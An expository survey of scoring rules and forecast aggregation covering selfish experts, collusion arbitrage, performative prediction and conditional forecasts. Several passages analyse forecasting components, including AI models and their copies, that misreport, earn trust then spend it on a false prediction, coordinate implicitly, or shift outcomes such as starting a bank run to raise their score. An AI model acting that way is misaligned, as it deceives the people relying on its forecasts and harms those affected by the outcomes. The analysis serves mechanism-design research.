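$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}-\eta\,\pi_{i,t}(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t}+\eta\,\pi_{i,t}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

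The component cannot influence the last term, and the factor multiplying $\ell_{i,t}$ was fixed before it reported. Its expected share is therefore a constant minus a fixed multiple of its expected loss, so if the loss is proper, an honest report maximizes that share. In the three-component example, an honest report now gives an expected share of 36.11%, and a report of 0.53 gives 36.10%.

The regret proof is short. Let $i^*$ be the best component in hindsight. It starts with a share of $1/K$, and its final share cannot exceed 1, so

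$$1\;\ge\;\frac1K\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta L_{i^*,t}).$$

Take logarithms and use the fact that $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ when $x\le\tfrac12$. The best component's relative losses add up to minus the regret $R$, and none of their squares exceeds 1, so

$$\eta R\;\le\;\ln K+\eta^2T.$$

Dividing by $\eta$ and setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For ten components and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 96, or just under 0.1 per round, where the maximum loss per round is 1.

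No rule can improve on this rate for losses in general, even when the components would be honest regardless of incentives. For squared error, Hedge can keep regret to the order of $\ln K$ regardless of the number of rounds, and Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule can match that. The proof also needs a bounded loss, which excludes the logarithmic score unless reports stay away from 0 and 1. If the aggregator sees only one component's report per round, Freeman and colleagues' variant of the rule has a weaker bound, of order $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$.

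Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on FiveThirtyEight's contest for forecasting American football, using the 302 people who had forecast all 267 games of a season. The rule's regret was almost identical to that of multiplicative weights, and Hedge did better than both. But all the rules received the same reports, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from the misreporting that the older rules encourage.

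### Raw weight and absolute loss

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers assume that a component tries to maximize its expected raw weight rather than its share of the total. This could describe a pollster whose published rating affects future business. If the update multiplies raw weight by a function $f(p,y)$ of the report $p$ and the outcome $y$, expected raw weight is the old weight times the expected value of $f$, so the rule is incentive-compatible exactly when $f$ is a proper scoring rule.

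The hard case in their model is an aggregator judged by absolute loss, the measure FiveThirtyEight was mainly using to rate pollsters at the time. If weights also depend on absolute loss, a component that believes an event has a 49% chance of happening does best by reporting 0%. If the event happens, that report has a loss of 1, whereas reporting 49% would have had a loss of 0.51. An aggregator that matched such reports perfectly would then have almost twice the loss of one that matched the components' actual beliefs.

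The aggregator can make the components report honestly again by basing their weights on a proper score, but then the components with the most weight may not be the ones with the lowest absolute loss. The table compares the aggregator's worst-case loss with the best component's loss after many rounds. A deterministic aggregator here must predict either yes or no.

| Aggregator | Honest components | Selfish components, best incentive-compatible rule found |
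|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2 times | 3.41 times |
| Randomised | 1 time | 2.62 times |

With selfish components, the standard deterministic rule can lose nearly four times as much as the best component. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, under absolute loss, no randomised rule can bring regret per round down to zero, whether or not it is incentive-compatible, although the proof for rules that are not incentive-compatible needs some mild technical conditions. Results in their simulations were better than the worst case, and the incentive-compatible rules had substantially lower regret than the standard ones.

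### Looking more than one round ahead

Weighted-Score Update guarantees honest reports only from components that look no further than the next round. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two components that start with equal shares. The first believes 0.7 in round one and 0.6 in round two, while the second reports 0.4 and then 0. The first expects to score much better than the second in round two. The share that moves between two components is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is either one's current share, so it is largest when their shares are equal. The first component therefore wants to enter round two with a share close to half, whatever happens in round one. At a step size of 0.5, its best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7, which raises its expected final share by about four millionths. This gain is negligible, but Freeman and colleagues could not rule out larger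 gains in other cases.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, removed the incentive entirely by using lotteries. Before each new round, their mechanism does the following with $N$ components:

1. For every past round, it picks one component at random as the candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the candidate's loss in that past round.
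3. It follows the component with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

If a contest always followed the component with the lowest total loss, one that had fallen behind would be tempted to gamble on extreme reports. The lotteries prevent this. With the draws for all other rounds held fixed, the current round's draw affects a component only through its chance of getting a point. This chance, $\tfrac1N(\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell)$, is a linear function of a proper loss, so honest reporting minimises it whether the component is ahead or behind, and whichever later round it cares about. The proof requires the mechanism to redraw all the lotteries in every round.

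This mechanism is noisy because only one component's loss counts from each past round, and a perfect forecast still earns the candidate a point half the time. Komiyama and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, whereas ordinary rules achieve $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with honest components. For $N = 100$ components and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt{TN}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ is about 215, before constants and the extra logarithm. They conjecture that no exactly honest mechanism can do better than $\sqrt{TN}$. Running a separate lottery for every component in every round would reduce the noise, but the mechanism would no longer be honest, because the same outcome would affect several components' points at once.

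The guarantee requires *belief independence*, which means each component believes that the outcome and the other components' reports in one round are statistically independent of those in every other round. Suppose a component has a single rival, which it believes is either always right or always wrong. In the first round, the rival reports 0 and the component believes the event has a 50% chance of happening. If the event does not happen, the rival is always right and the component has little chance of winning later. The component should therefore report close to 100%, to do as well as possible in the case where it can still win. Beliefs like these are common, because a poor polling method stays poor for a whole election and a model with a gap in its training data keeps making the same mistake. The analysis also fixes all beliefs before the first round, so it does not cover components whose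 reports alter later events.

Components that forecast the same event more than once can also withhold information. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) considers forecasters who take turns updating a public forecast and are rewarded for how much they improve its score. In one example, an expert gets clues about a number on Sunday and Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so the number lies halfway between any two clues that differ. If the expert shares Sunday's clue, the public has a 50% chance of learning the number on Monday. An expert who waits has all three clues by Tuesday, and a 75% chance of being the one to announce the number. Waiting is better under the logarithmic score, which rewards exact answers heavily enough.

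Ban's preferred remedy is to reward an improvement less the later it comes. A steep enough discount restores prompt honesty under fairly mild conditions, but not in the clue example, where the outcome and one clue together determine the other. When the forecasters' evidence is normally distributed, the logarithmic score makes prompt honesty best even without a discount if their evidence is only weakly correlated, while the Brier score never does for repeated forecasts.

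### Earning trust in order to spend it

A component might also predict honestly and well for a long time to gain weight, then use that weight to push through a false prediction for a purpose of its own. An aggregator can at best limit the damage from such a prediction.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a rule for websites that predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. A market had emerged for buying high ratings on the article site Digg, and an attacker can often create many accounts. Their *influence limiter*, introduced in 2007, processes ratings one at a time. It records how much each rater moved the prediction and, once the target user has rated the item, whether that move reduced or increased the error. Each rater's credit is a small starting amount plus their net improvement to predictions so far. The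 limiter shrinks a rater's next move until the worst harm it could do is no greater than that credit.

Suppose accuracy is measured by squared error, the current forecast that a user will like an article is 50%, and a new rater would raise it to 90%. If the user dislikes the article, raising the forecast to 90% would increase the error from 0.25 to 0.81. A rater with a credit of 0.01 can therefore move the forecast only to about 51%. If the user likes the article, the rater's credit roughly doubles. A rater who is right every time in this situation has full influence after seven articles. With a starting credit a hundred times smaller, 0.0001, the rater needs fourteen.

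If each of $n$ accounts starts with a credit of $c/n$, an attacker with $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ of net damage in total. Unlike the guarantee for a median, this doesn't require an honest majority. An account that merely repeats the current forecast changes nothing and so earns no credit. The limiter also discards good advice from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order $\log(n/c)$, and that in the worst case every rule with the same protection loses about as much, because an informed newcomer looks like a lucky guesser until there are many ratings. So no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts.

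The limiter bounds only *net* damage, which a patient component can exploit. Because the limiter adds up errors as if all items mattered equally, a component can earn credit on a hundred trivial questions and use it on one that decides something important, and its total will still satisfy the bound. A designer who knows in advance which questions matter can count errors on them more heavily, so that a component needs more credit to influence them. Resnick and Sami point out that the limiter also measures only the immediate change in the prediction, so it misses the harm from a rating that misleads later raters.

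*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a later protocol for users who must repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol also limits the damage from each malicious user. An honest user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions and does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want incompatible things.

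### Collusion

The honesty proofs so far consider one component at a time. Suppose two components believe 0.4 and 0.6 and report honestly. Their Brier losses are 0.36 and 0.16 respectively if the event happens, and the reverse if it doesn't, so together they lose 0.52 either way. If both report 0.5, they lose 0.25 each, or 0.50 together, in either outcome. If they also make a side bet of 0.10 at even odds, which the first loses if the event happens, each ends up losing 0.01 less than by honest reporting, whatever the outcome.

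Economists call such a risk-free joint profit *arbitrage*. With the Brier score, a group whose members all report the group's mean belief gains the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and that mean, so groups that disagree more gain more. Chun and Shachter prove in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) that every strictly proper scoring rule allows arbitrage whenever the members of a group disagree. Several more elaborate schemes also allow it, including one that pays each forecaster their score minus the average score. The payments in that scheme sum to zero, so a whole panel cannot profit together, but part of the panel can profit at the expense of the rest.

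Weighted-Score Update has the same form and weakness. Suppose three components have equal weight, two of them believe 0.4 and 0.6, and the step size is 0.5. If those two both report 0.5 instead of their beliefs, their combined share of the weight ends up 0.11 percentage points higher in either outcome, and the third component's share is lower by the same amount. The two cannot trade weight with each other, but a single owner of both would care only about their total.

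*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* includes a result that seems to contradict this. It states that, under a proper rule, honest reports also maximise the total expected raw weight of any group, where each member's expectation is based on its own belief. By this measure the two components do lose by colluding, since each expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting honestly and 0.25 from reporting 0.5. However, each also expects to win 0.02 from the side bet, which more than makes up the difference.

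Collusion hurts the aggregator even if the pooled forecast stays the same, because it hides disagreement and erases the differences in accuracy that any weight update depends on. The aggregator also can't assume that the colluders reported the mean of their beliefs. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts who believe 40%, 50% and 90% make a sure profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%.

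Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that a strictly proper scheme without arbitrage existed. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) found one that works if all reports stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. However, it may need payments on the order of $10^{13}$ for five forecasters who report between 0.1 and 0.9, and scaling the payments down leaves almost no reward for accuracy when the average report is near 50%. They also found schemes that work for all reports if honesty need not be strictly best every time. The simplest pays a dollar to anyone who gave the true outcome a probability above 50%, but a forecaster who believes 60% can report 90% without lowering their expected payment. Adding a payment based on the score of the median report ensures that every lie lowers the forecaster's expected payment for some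 combination of the others' reports.

Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper scheme with no arbitrage at all. With $m$ forecasters and a yes-or-no event, forecaster $i$ receives

$$S(p_i)-(m-1)^2\,S(\bar p_{-i})+\alpha\,\bar p_{-i}^{\,*},$$

where $S$ is one minus twice the squared error, $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average of the others' reports, and $\bar p_{-i}^{\,*}$ is the probability which that average gives to the actual outcome. The constant $\alpha$ must be negative or at least $4(m-1)^2$. Only the first term depends on the forecaster's own report, so honesty is strictly best for anyone acting alone.

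Three forecasters are enough to show why collusion doesn't pay. Let $q_i$ be the distance between forecaster $i$'s report and the outcome. Leaving out the constants and the $\alpha$ term, the first two forecasters together receive

$$-2q_1^2-2q_2^2+2(q_1+q_3)^2+2(q_2+q_3)^2=4q_3(q_1+q_2)+4q_3^2.$$

The squares of $q_1$ and $q_2$ cancel, so the pair's income depends only on the sum of their reports. Moving from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 does not change their income. Changing the sum raises their income in one outcome and lowers it in the other. The $\alpha$ term is needed only when the third forecaster reports 0 or 1, so a designer who bans such reports can leave it out.

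The scheme removes only gains that are certain, and it pays forecasters more when the others are wrong. Suppose two forecasters both believe 50%, a third reports 10%, and $\alpha$ is zero. If the first two both report 40%, each loses a little accuracy but also makes the other's comparison group less accurate when the event happens. Their expected joint income rises by 0.32. If each were paid a separate Brier score, these two would have no reason to lie, since they agree. Neyman and Roughgarden use the term *expected arbitrage* for a joint gain that every member expects but that is not guaranteed, and they suggest studying it further.

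## Scoring predictions that change their own outcome

The guarantees so far assume that the components' reports don't affect events. Public forecasts often break this assumption. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

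Economists have long disputed whether anyone can forecast such events correctly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome and make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction. Their argument uses a *reaction function* $f$, which maps an announced probability $p$ to the probability $f(p)$ that the event has after the announcement. A fixed point satisfies $f(p) = p$, and at least one exists if $f$ is continuous. The graph of $f$ cannot start below the diagonal at $p = 0$ or end above it at $p = 1$, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

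In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the reaction function is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at the three fixed points (10%, 60% and 90%). An announcement of 75% raises the chance of a run to 77.2%.

A reaction function that jumps may have no fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an event that is certain after any announcement up to 50% and impossible after any higher one. Jumps also occur in practice. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

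### The best score and the correct forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance that a parliament will pass a bill, and some wavering members like to join the winning side. The fixed point is 70%, and each extra percentage point in the announcement adds 0.2 points to the real chance. In other words, $f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2\,(p - 0.7)$, a straight line with a slope of 0.2. The expected Brier score is then

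$$-\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2 - f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr).$$

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second is the penalty for the event's own uncertainty, which even a perfectly honest forecaster incurs. When nobody can influence the event, the second term is constant and only accuracy matters, but here the forecaster can reduce that term by influencing the event.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected score |
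|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.0% | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | −0.2240 |
| 70% (fixed point) | 70.0% | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | −0.2073 |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | −0.2080 |
| 90% | 74.0% | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | −0.2180 |

The best announcement is about 76.7%, which gives the bill a 71.3% chance of passing. The accuracy penalty grows with the square of the error, so raising the announcement from 70% to 71% adds only 0.00006 to it, while the reduced uncertainty improves the score by about 0.0008.

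Perdomo and colleagues call an announcement *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score once its own effects count. They call it *performatively stable* if no other announcement would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable announcements are exactly the fixed points. Their example is a biased coin that behaves just like the bill. If an announcement of 50% leads to a chance of $\tfrac12+\mu$, and the slope is $\alpha$, then the stable announcement is $\mu/(1-\alpha)$ above one half and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\alpha)$ above it. For the bill, $\mu$ is 0.16 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the stable announcement is 70% and the optimal one is about 76.7%.

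The second formula breaks down at a slope of one half, where the best announcement jumps to certainty. If the fixed point is 51% and the slope is 0.5, the forecaster's best announcement is 100%, which gives the event a 75.5% chance. At a slope of 0.9, the same announcement would give it a 95.1% chance. The forecast would look fairly accurate even though it had turned a roughly even chance into a near certainty, so a good track record does not show that a forecaster did not influence the event.

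Announcing a higher probability can also make the event less likely. With a slope of −0.2 and a fixed point of 70%, the best-scoring announcement is 67.1%, because understating the chance raises it to 70.6%.

To find the optimal announcement, a forecaster needs to know how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that the data from one deployed model generally contain no information about how another would have performed. A component that has never varied its reports, and has no other way to learn how people react to them, therefore cannot work out how to exploit those reactions. Selection among many components can still find reports that do so by trial and error. Checking a fixed point is easier than finding the optimum, since it only requires comparing forecasts with what followed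 them.

### Why every strictly proper rule has this problem

Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability $p$. For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is lowest at 50% and rises to zero at both ends. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability. Under a proper rule, honesty gives the highest expected score at every probability, so $G$ is the maximum of these lines and is therefore convex. If the rule is strictly proper, $G$ is strictly convex and must rise towards at least one end. A strictly proper rule therefore makes honesty the best strategy when the forecast cannot affect the event, but it also gives honest forecasters higher expected scores at some probabilities than at others.

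For smooth rules, a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery gives the expected score of reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$ as $G(p) + G'(p)(q-p)$. Oesterheld and colleagues replace $q$ with $f(p)$ and look for the best report. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The left side is the error in the best report, and $f'(p)$ is the slope of the reaction function. The fraction compares the reward for moving the event, $G'$, with the penalty for inaccuracy, $G''$. (If the best report is 0 or 1, the right side is only an upper limit on the size of the error.)

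For the Brier score, the fraction is $p - \tfrac12$, so an optimal report can be off by at most half the slope, which is 10 percentage points for the bill. For the logarithmic score, the fraction never exceeds about 0.22, so the largest possible error is less than half as big. Under that score, the best announcement about the bill is 75.2%, which makes the chance 71.0%.

The formula also implies that the best report is rarely honest. The error is zero only if the reaction function is flat at that point or $G$ is at its minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also prove that for every strictly proper rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function with a slope below one has that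 point as its only fixed point, yet another report scores higher. The proof starts with a reaction function that makes the event's probability equal to whatever is reported. Some other report must then score higher than the chosen point, and it still does if the function is changed to pull probabilities very slightly towards that point.

In the bank run example, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing a 100% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance 94.6%. The expected score is −0.054, compared with −0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. The best low forecast, about 3%, scores only −0.078 because some depositors panic anyway. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises false certainty without limit, the best announcement is still about 97%. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore start the run, even though it has no stake in the bank.

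### Steeper rules and their price

The formula suggests a remedy, which is to choose a rule for which $G'/G''$ is small everywhere. An exponential function does this, since its derivative is a multiple of itself. Take $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$ for some large $K$. The forecaster receives

$$e^{Kp}\left(\tfrac1K + 1 - p\right) \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad e^{Kp}\left(\tfrac1K - p\right) \text{ if it does not.}$$

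This rule is strictly proper, and the error in the best report is at most the slope divided by $K$. With $K = 20$, the best report about the bill is 71.25%, which makes the actual chance 70.25%. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that, for events with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a designer can make the error as small as they like.

The drawback of this rule is that its penalties are very uneven. A small misreport near 90% costs the forecaster $e^{16}$ (about 8.9 million) times as much as an equally large one near 10%. If the first costs $1,000, the second costs about a hundredth of a cent. Between 25% and 75%, the factor is still about 22,000. A human forecaster would have little reason to take care over low probabilities, and a model trained on such a score might never learn to predict them well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule with the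 same guarantee can avoid this problem, because the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The exponential rule also gives a higher score at a higher fixed point than at a lower one, so it would favour the 90% forecast of a bank run over the 10% one. A mirror-image rule would favour the 10% forecast. Who should choose among several fixed points is a separate problem that accuracy alone doesn't settle.

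With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose a law may pass, fail or go to a committee. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and $G$ is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of $G$ receive the same expected score. Now suppose that shifting the announcement sideways along a contour moves the real probabilities uphill. The uphill movement raises the forecaster's expected score, and the sideways error lowers it. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, the contour would have to bend sharply. But some contour surrounds a sizeable area in the middle of the triangle, so part of it is nearly straight, and there a suitable reaction function lets the forecaster score higher by lying.

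This result rules out perfect accuracy, but predictions can still be useful. When predictions influence the outcome weakly, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 times the steepness of the reaction function, though the true minimum may be higher. Errors under ordinary scoring rules can be much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five outcomes under the quadratic score, using 1,000 random linear reaction functions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which could mean overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of these runs.

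In these simulations the announcement alone determined the probabilities, so most real forecasts should have smaller errors. The size of the error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). A forecaster gains little by nudging five equally likely outcomes, but gains more when one outcome is already likelier than the rest.

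### Audits

A client could also punish misreports directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the gap between the report and the probability before the announcement. If the expected penalty equals the squared gap, the best announcement about the bill falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. If it is five times the squared gap, the best announcement is 70.7%. No finite penalty brings it down to exactly 70%, because for small enough misreports the penalty is smaller than the gain from influence. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

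Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule and paying the forecaster a fixed salary minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable event, and honesty is the best strategy. However, the auditor has to know the original probability at least roughly, and a client with that knowledge may not need the forecaster. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

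An honest forecast in this scheme can become inaccurate once it is announced. In one of Chan's models, confident forecasts make an event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. If the original chance is 70%, announcing 70% lowers it to 66.8%. The auditor would approve this forecast, but anyone who relied on it would be slightly wrong. A client can avoid choosing between honesty and accuracy after the announcement by asking for forecasts conditional on each possible action, as Boeken and colleagues do. This works provided that people react to the forecast only through those actions.

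### Small weights leave little to exploit

Now suppose that the public sees only a weighted average of many forecasts. A component with weight $w$ can move the announced figure by only $w$ times the change in its own report, so the slope it faces is $w$ times the original slope. If the component still receives a Brier score for its own report, and all the others report 70% on the bill, its best report is:

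| Weight | Best report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 70.4% |
| 1% | 70.04% |

The component pays the full penalty for its own inaccuracy, but its influence on the event shrinks with its weight.

The other components may shade their reports too. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider a simple prediction market in which traders report at the same time, and each trader's share of the capital serves as a weight. They look at *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no trader can gain by changing their report while the others keep theirs. With two outcomes, trader $n$'s report $p_n$ then differs from the event's actual probability by at most

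$$w_n\,\bigl|f'(\hat p)\bigr|\,\frac{|G'(p_n)|}{G''(p_n)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the market's forecast. This is the earlier error multiplied by the trader's weight. If ten equal traders forecast the bill, each reports 70.5% in equilibrium, and its chance is 70.1%. As the largest weight shrinks towards zero, the individual reports, the market's forecast and the actual probability all come together.

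One large trader is enough to make the market's prediction inaccurate. Suppose one trader holds half the capital and fifty others hold 1% each. In equilibrium the large trader reports 72.5%, the small ones report 70.3%, and the market announces 71.4%. The bill's actual chance is 70.3%, as the small traders reported, so the market's figure is 1.1 points too high. A reader could follow the small traders instead, but if everybody did, the small traders' reports would become the announcement that affects the event.

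The model is also limited because it assumes that all traders know the reaction function and report only once. Oesterheld and colleagues do not show that an equilibrium always exists. A small weight does not remove an outside stake, since someone who profits from the bill's passage may accept a poor score to make passage slightly more likely.

### Copies add up

The equilibrium argument depends on each component treating the other reports as fixed. A more predictable event raises every component's score, but only the component that exaggerates loses accuracy by doing so. If nine of ten equal components announced 76.7% on the bill, the tenth would do best to report 71.7% and benefit from the others' exaggeration. When every component chooses its report this way, the exaggeration almost disappears.

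Ten copies of one model cannot take advantage of each other in this way, because they all give the same report on the same input. Any change to the model changes all ten reports, so the full slope of 0.2 applies to them together. Their best common report is 76.7%, the same as for a single component with all the weight. If only five of the ten are copies and the others report 70%, the five have a combined weight of 50% and their best common report is 72.5%.

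Copies of one model can act together without communicating or planning. Suppose each newspaper in the earlier example of a thousand towns averaged the forecasts of ten copies of one model, and the publishers still dropped the worst-scoring models. The models that calmed depositors would survive as before, even though each copy had only a tenth of the weight in its town's average. Copies that reason about their situation could reach the same result if each assumes that the others will report whatever it reports. Human traders with a common owner can also act together, but they have to arrange it.

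A designer who wants to rely on small weights should therefore add up the weights of all components that change together. Different models trained on similar data are an intermediate case. Their reports may change together on some questions and separately on others, so the number of models is a poor guide to how much protection the average gives.

### Learners that take outcomes as given

Some components, such as no-regret learners, do not search for the most profitable announcement. Regret compares the learner's score with a rival's on the outcomes that actually occurred. Oesterheld and colleagues use a demanding benchmark, a rival who knows in each round the probability $f(p_t)$ that results from the learner's announcement $p_t$. Under a strictly proper score, the rival's best report is $f(p_t)$, so the learner's expected regret is exactly what it loses through inaccuracy. If the reaction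 function $f$ and the scores are continuous, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average gap between $p_t$ and $f(p_t)$ does. Making the event more predictable does not in itself reduce the learner's regret, because the rival predicts the same event.

The definition of regret matters here. If the benchmark also accounts for how other announcements would have changed the outcomes, as in work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, a no-regret learner reaches the performative optimum and exaggerates again.

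Farina and Perdomo prove a result for the usual benchmark, the best single prediction or model in hindsight, without assuming anything about how people react. They run any deterministic no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds, keep all the models it produced, and then use one of them at random for each new prediction. This mixture is performatively stable up to an error of regret divided by $T$, meaning that, in expectation, no single model would do better by more than that on the outcomes the mixture produces. The proof compares the mixture's expected loss with the losses during training. They differ only by sampling noise, which averages to zero because the algorithm fixes each model before the outcome is drawn.

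Randomising over models helps where no single forecast can be right. In the example where the event happens only if the announced forecast is 50% or lower, a learner that refits its forecast to the latest outcome alternates between 0% and 100% forever. If it instead announces the average of all past outcomes, its forecast settles close to 50%, and the event happens about half the time. A mixture also avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable model. Even when one exists, finding it can be *PPAD-hard*, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient general method and doubt that there is one.

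The theorem also covers several learners whose predictions jointly shape events, such as navigation apps that all affect the same traffic. If each has low regret on its own predictions, the mixture over their joint history is stable for all of them. Earlier results required the learners' combined influence to be small, which is harder to achieve with more learners. Farina and Perdomo's proof doesn't require this, and it holds even if the learners are identical, so copies that learn in this way are as stable as a single learner. Small weights, however, no longer protect against predictors that maximise their score if those predictors are copies.

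Stability is a weak standard, however. Suppose an event has a 50% chance after an announcement of 50%, is certain after any higher one, and is impossible after any lower one. A forecaster who always announces 50% is right about the frequency, and the outcomes give them no reason to change, but they have the worst expected Brier score of any fixed point. Announcing 100% would also be correct and would score perfectly. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every bounded statistical test of whether its probabilities match the outcomes and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

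## Scoring forecasts that guide a decision

Forecasts often change events only because somebody acts on them. A government that expects rising infections may impose a lockdown, and a hospital may give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of death. In such cases, the decision maker can ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability of the outcome under each possible action. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for several emission scenarios.

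### When a correct forecast exists

Boeken (2026) gives a numerical version of the Covid-19 case in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. The chance of a large wave is 80% without a lockdown and 25% with one, and the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast is above 50%. No single number can be a correct forecast, because any forecast above 50% triggers a lockdown and makes the chance 25%, while any other forecast leaves it at 80%. A forecast that states both chances, 80% without a lockdown and 25% with one, is correct whatever the government does.

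Boeken and colleagues worked out when this remedy is certain to succeed. They represent a situation with a diagram of causes and effects that includes the forecast, the condition and the outcome. A correct conditional forecast exists for every system that fits the diagram if and only if the condition *separates* the forecast from the outcome. In the Covid case, this means the forecast affects infections only through the lockdown. The chance of a wave given a lockdown is then the same whatever the forecast, so the forecaster can report that chance.

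To prove the other direction, suppose the forecast also affects the outcome other than through the condition, perhaps because some people who read it stay at home even without a lockdown. The same diagram then also fits a system in which no wave comes if the forecaster says a wave is certain, and a wave always comes after any other forecast, so no forecast can be correct. Other systems with the same diagram may have a correct forecast, but the diagram doesn't guarantee one. Separation can also fail if a hidden factor, such as a new variant that only officials know about, affects both the lockdown and the infections.

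The list of actions therefore has to be detailed enough to include the choices a forecaster could influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecaster could still influence the order, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap.

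### A lie that nobody tests

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, another forecast may score higher. Hudson recounts an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. Action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 50% and action 2 with probability 25%. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. An expert who knows both probabilities receives the logarithmic score for the forecast about the action taken.

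If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected score is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. Suppose the expert instead reports 20% for action 1 and the true 25% for action 2. The decision maker now takes action 2, and the expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.56.$$

The expert gains because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The false 20% forecast doesn't lower the expert's score, because nobody tries action 1.

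Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is *symmetric* if it treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without knowing which outcome the decision maker prefers. To see why the result holds for two outcomes, let $G(p)$ again be the expected score of an honest forecast when the probability is $p$. Symmetry means that $G(p) = G(1-p)$, and strict properness makes $G$ strictly convex, so $G$ is lowest at 50%. The expert would therefore rather be scored on the 25% action than on the 50% one.

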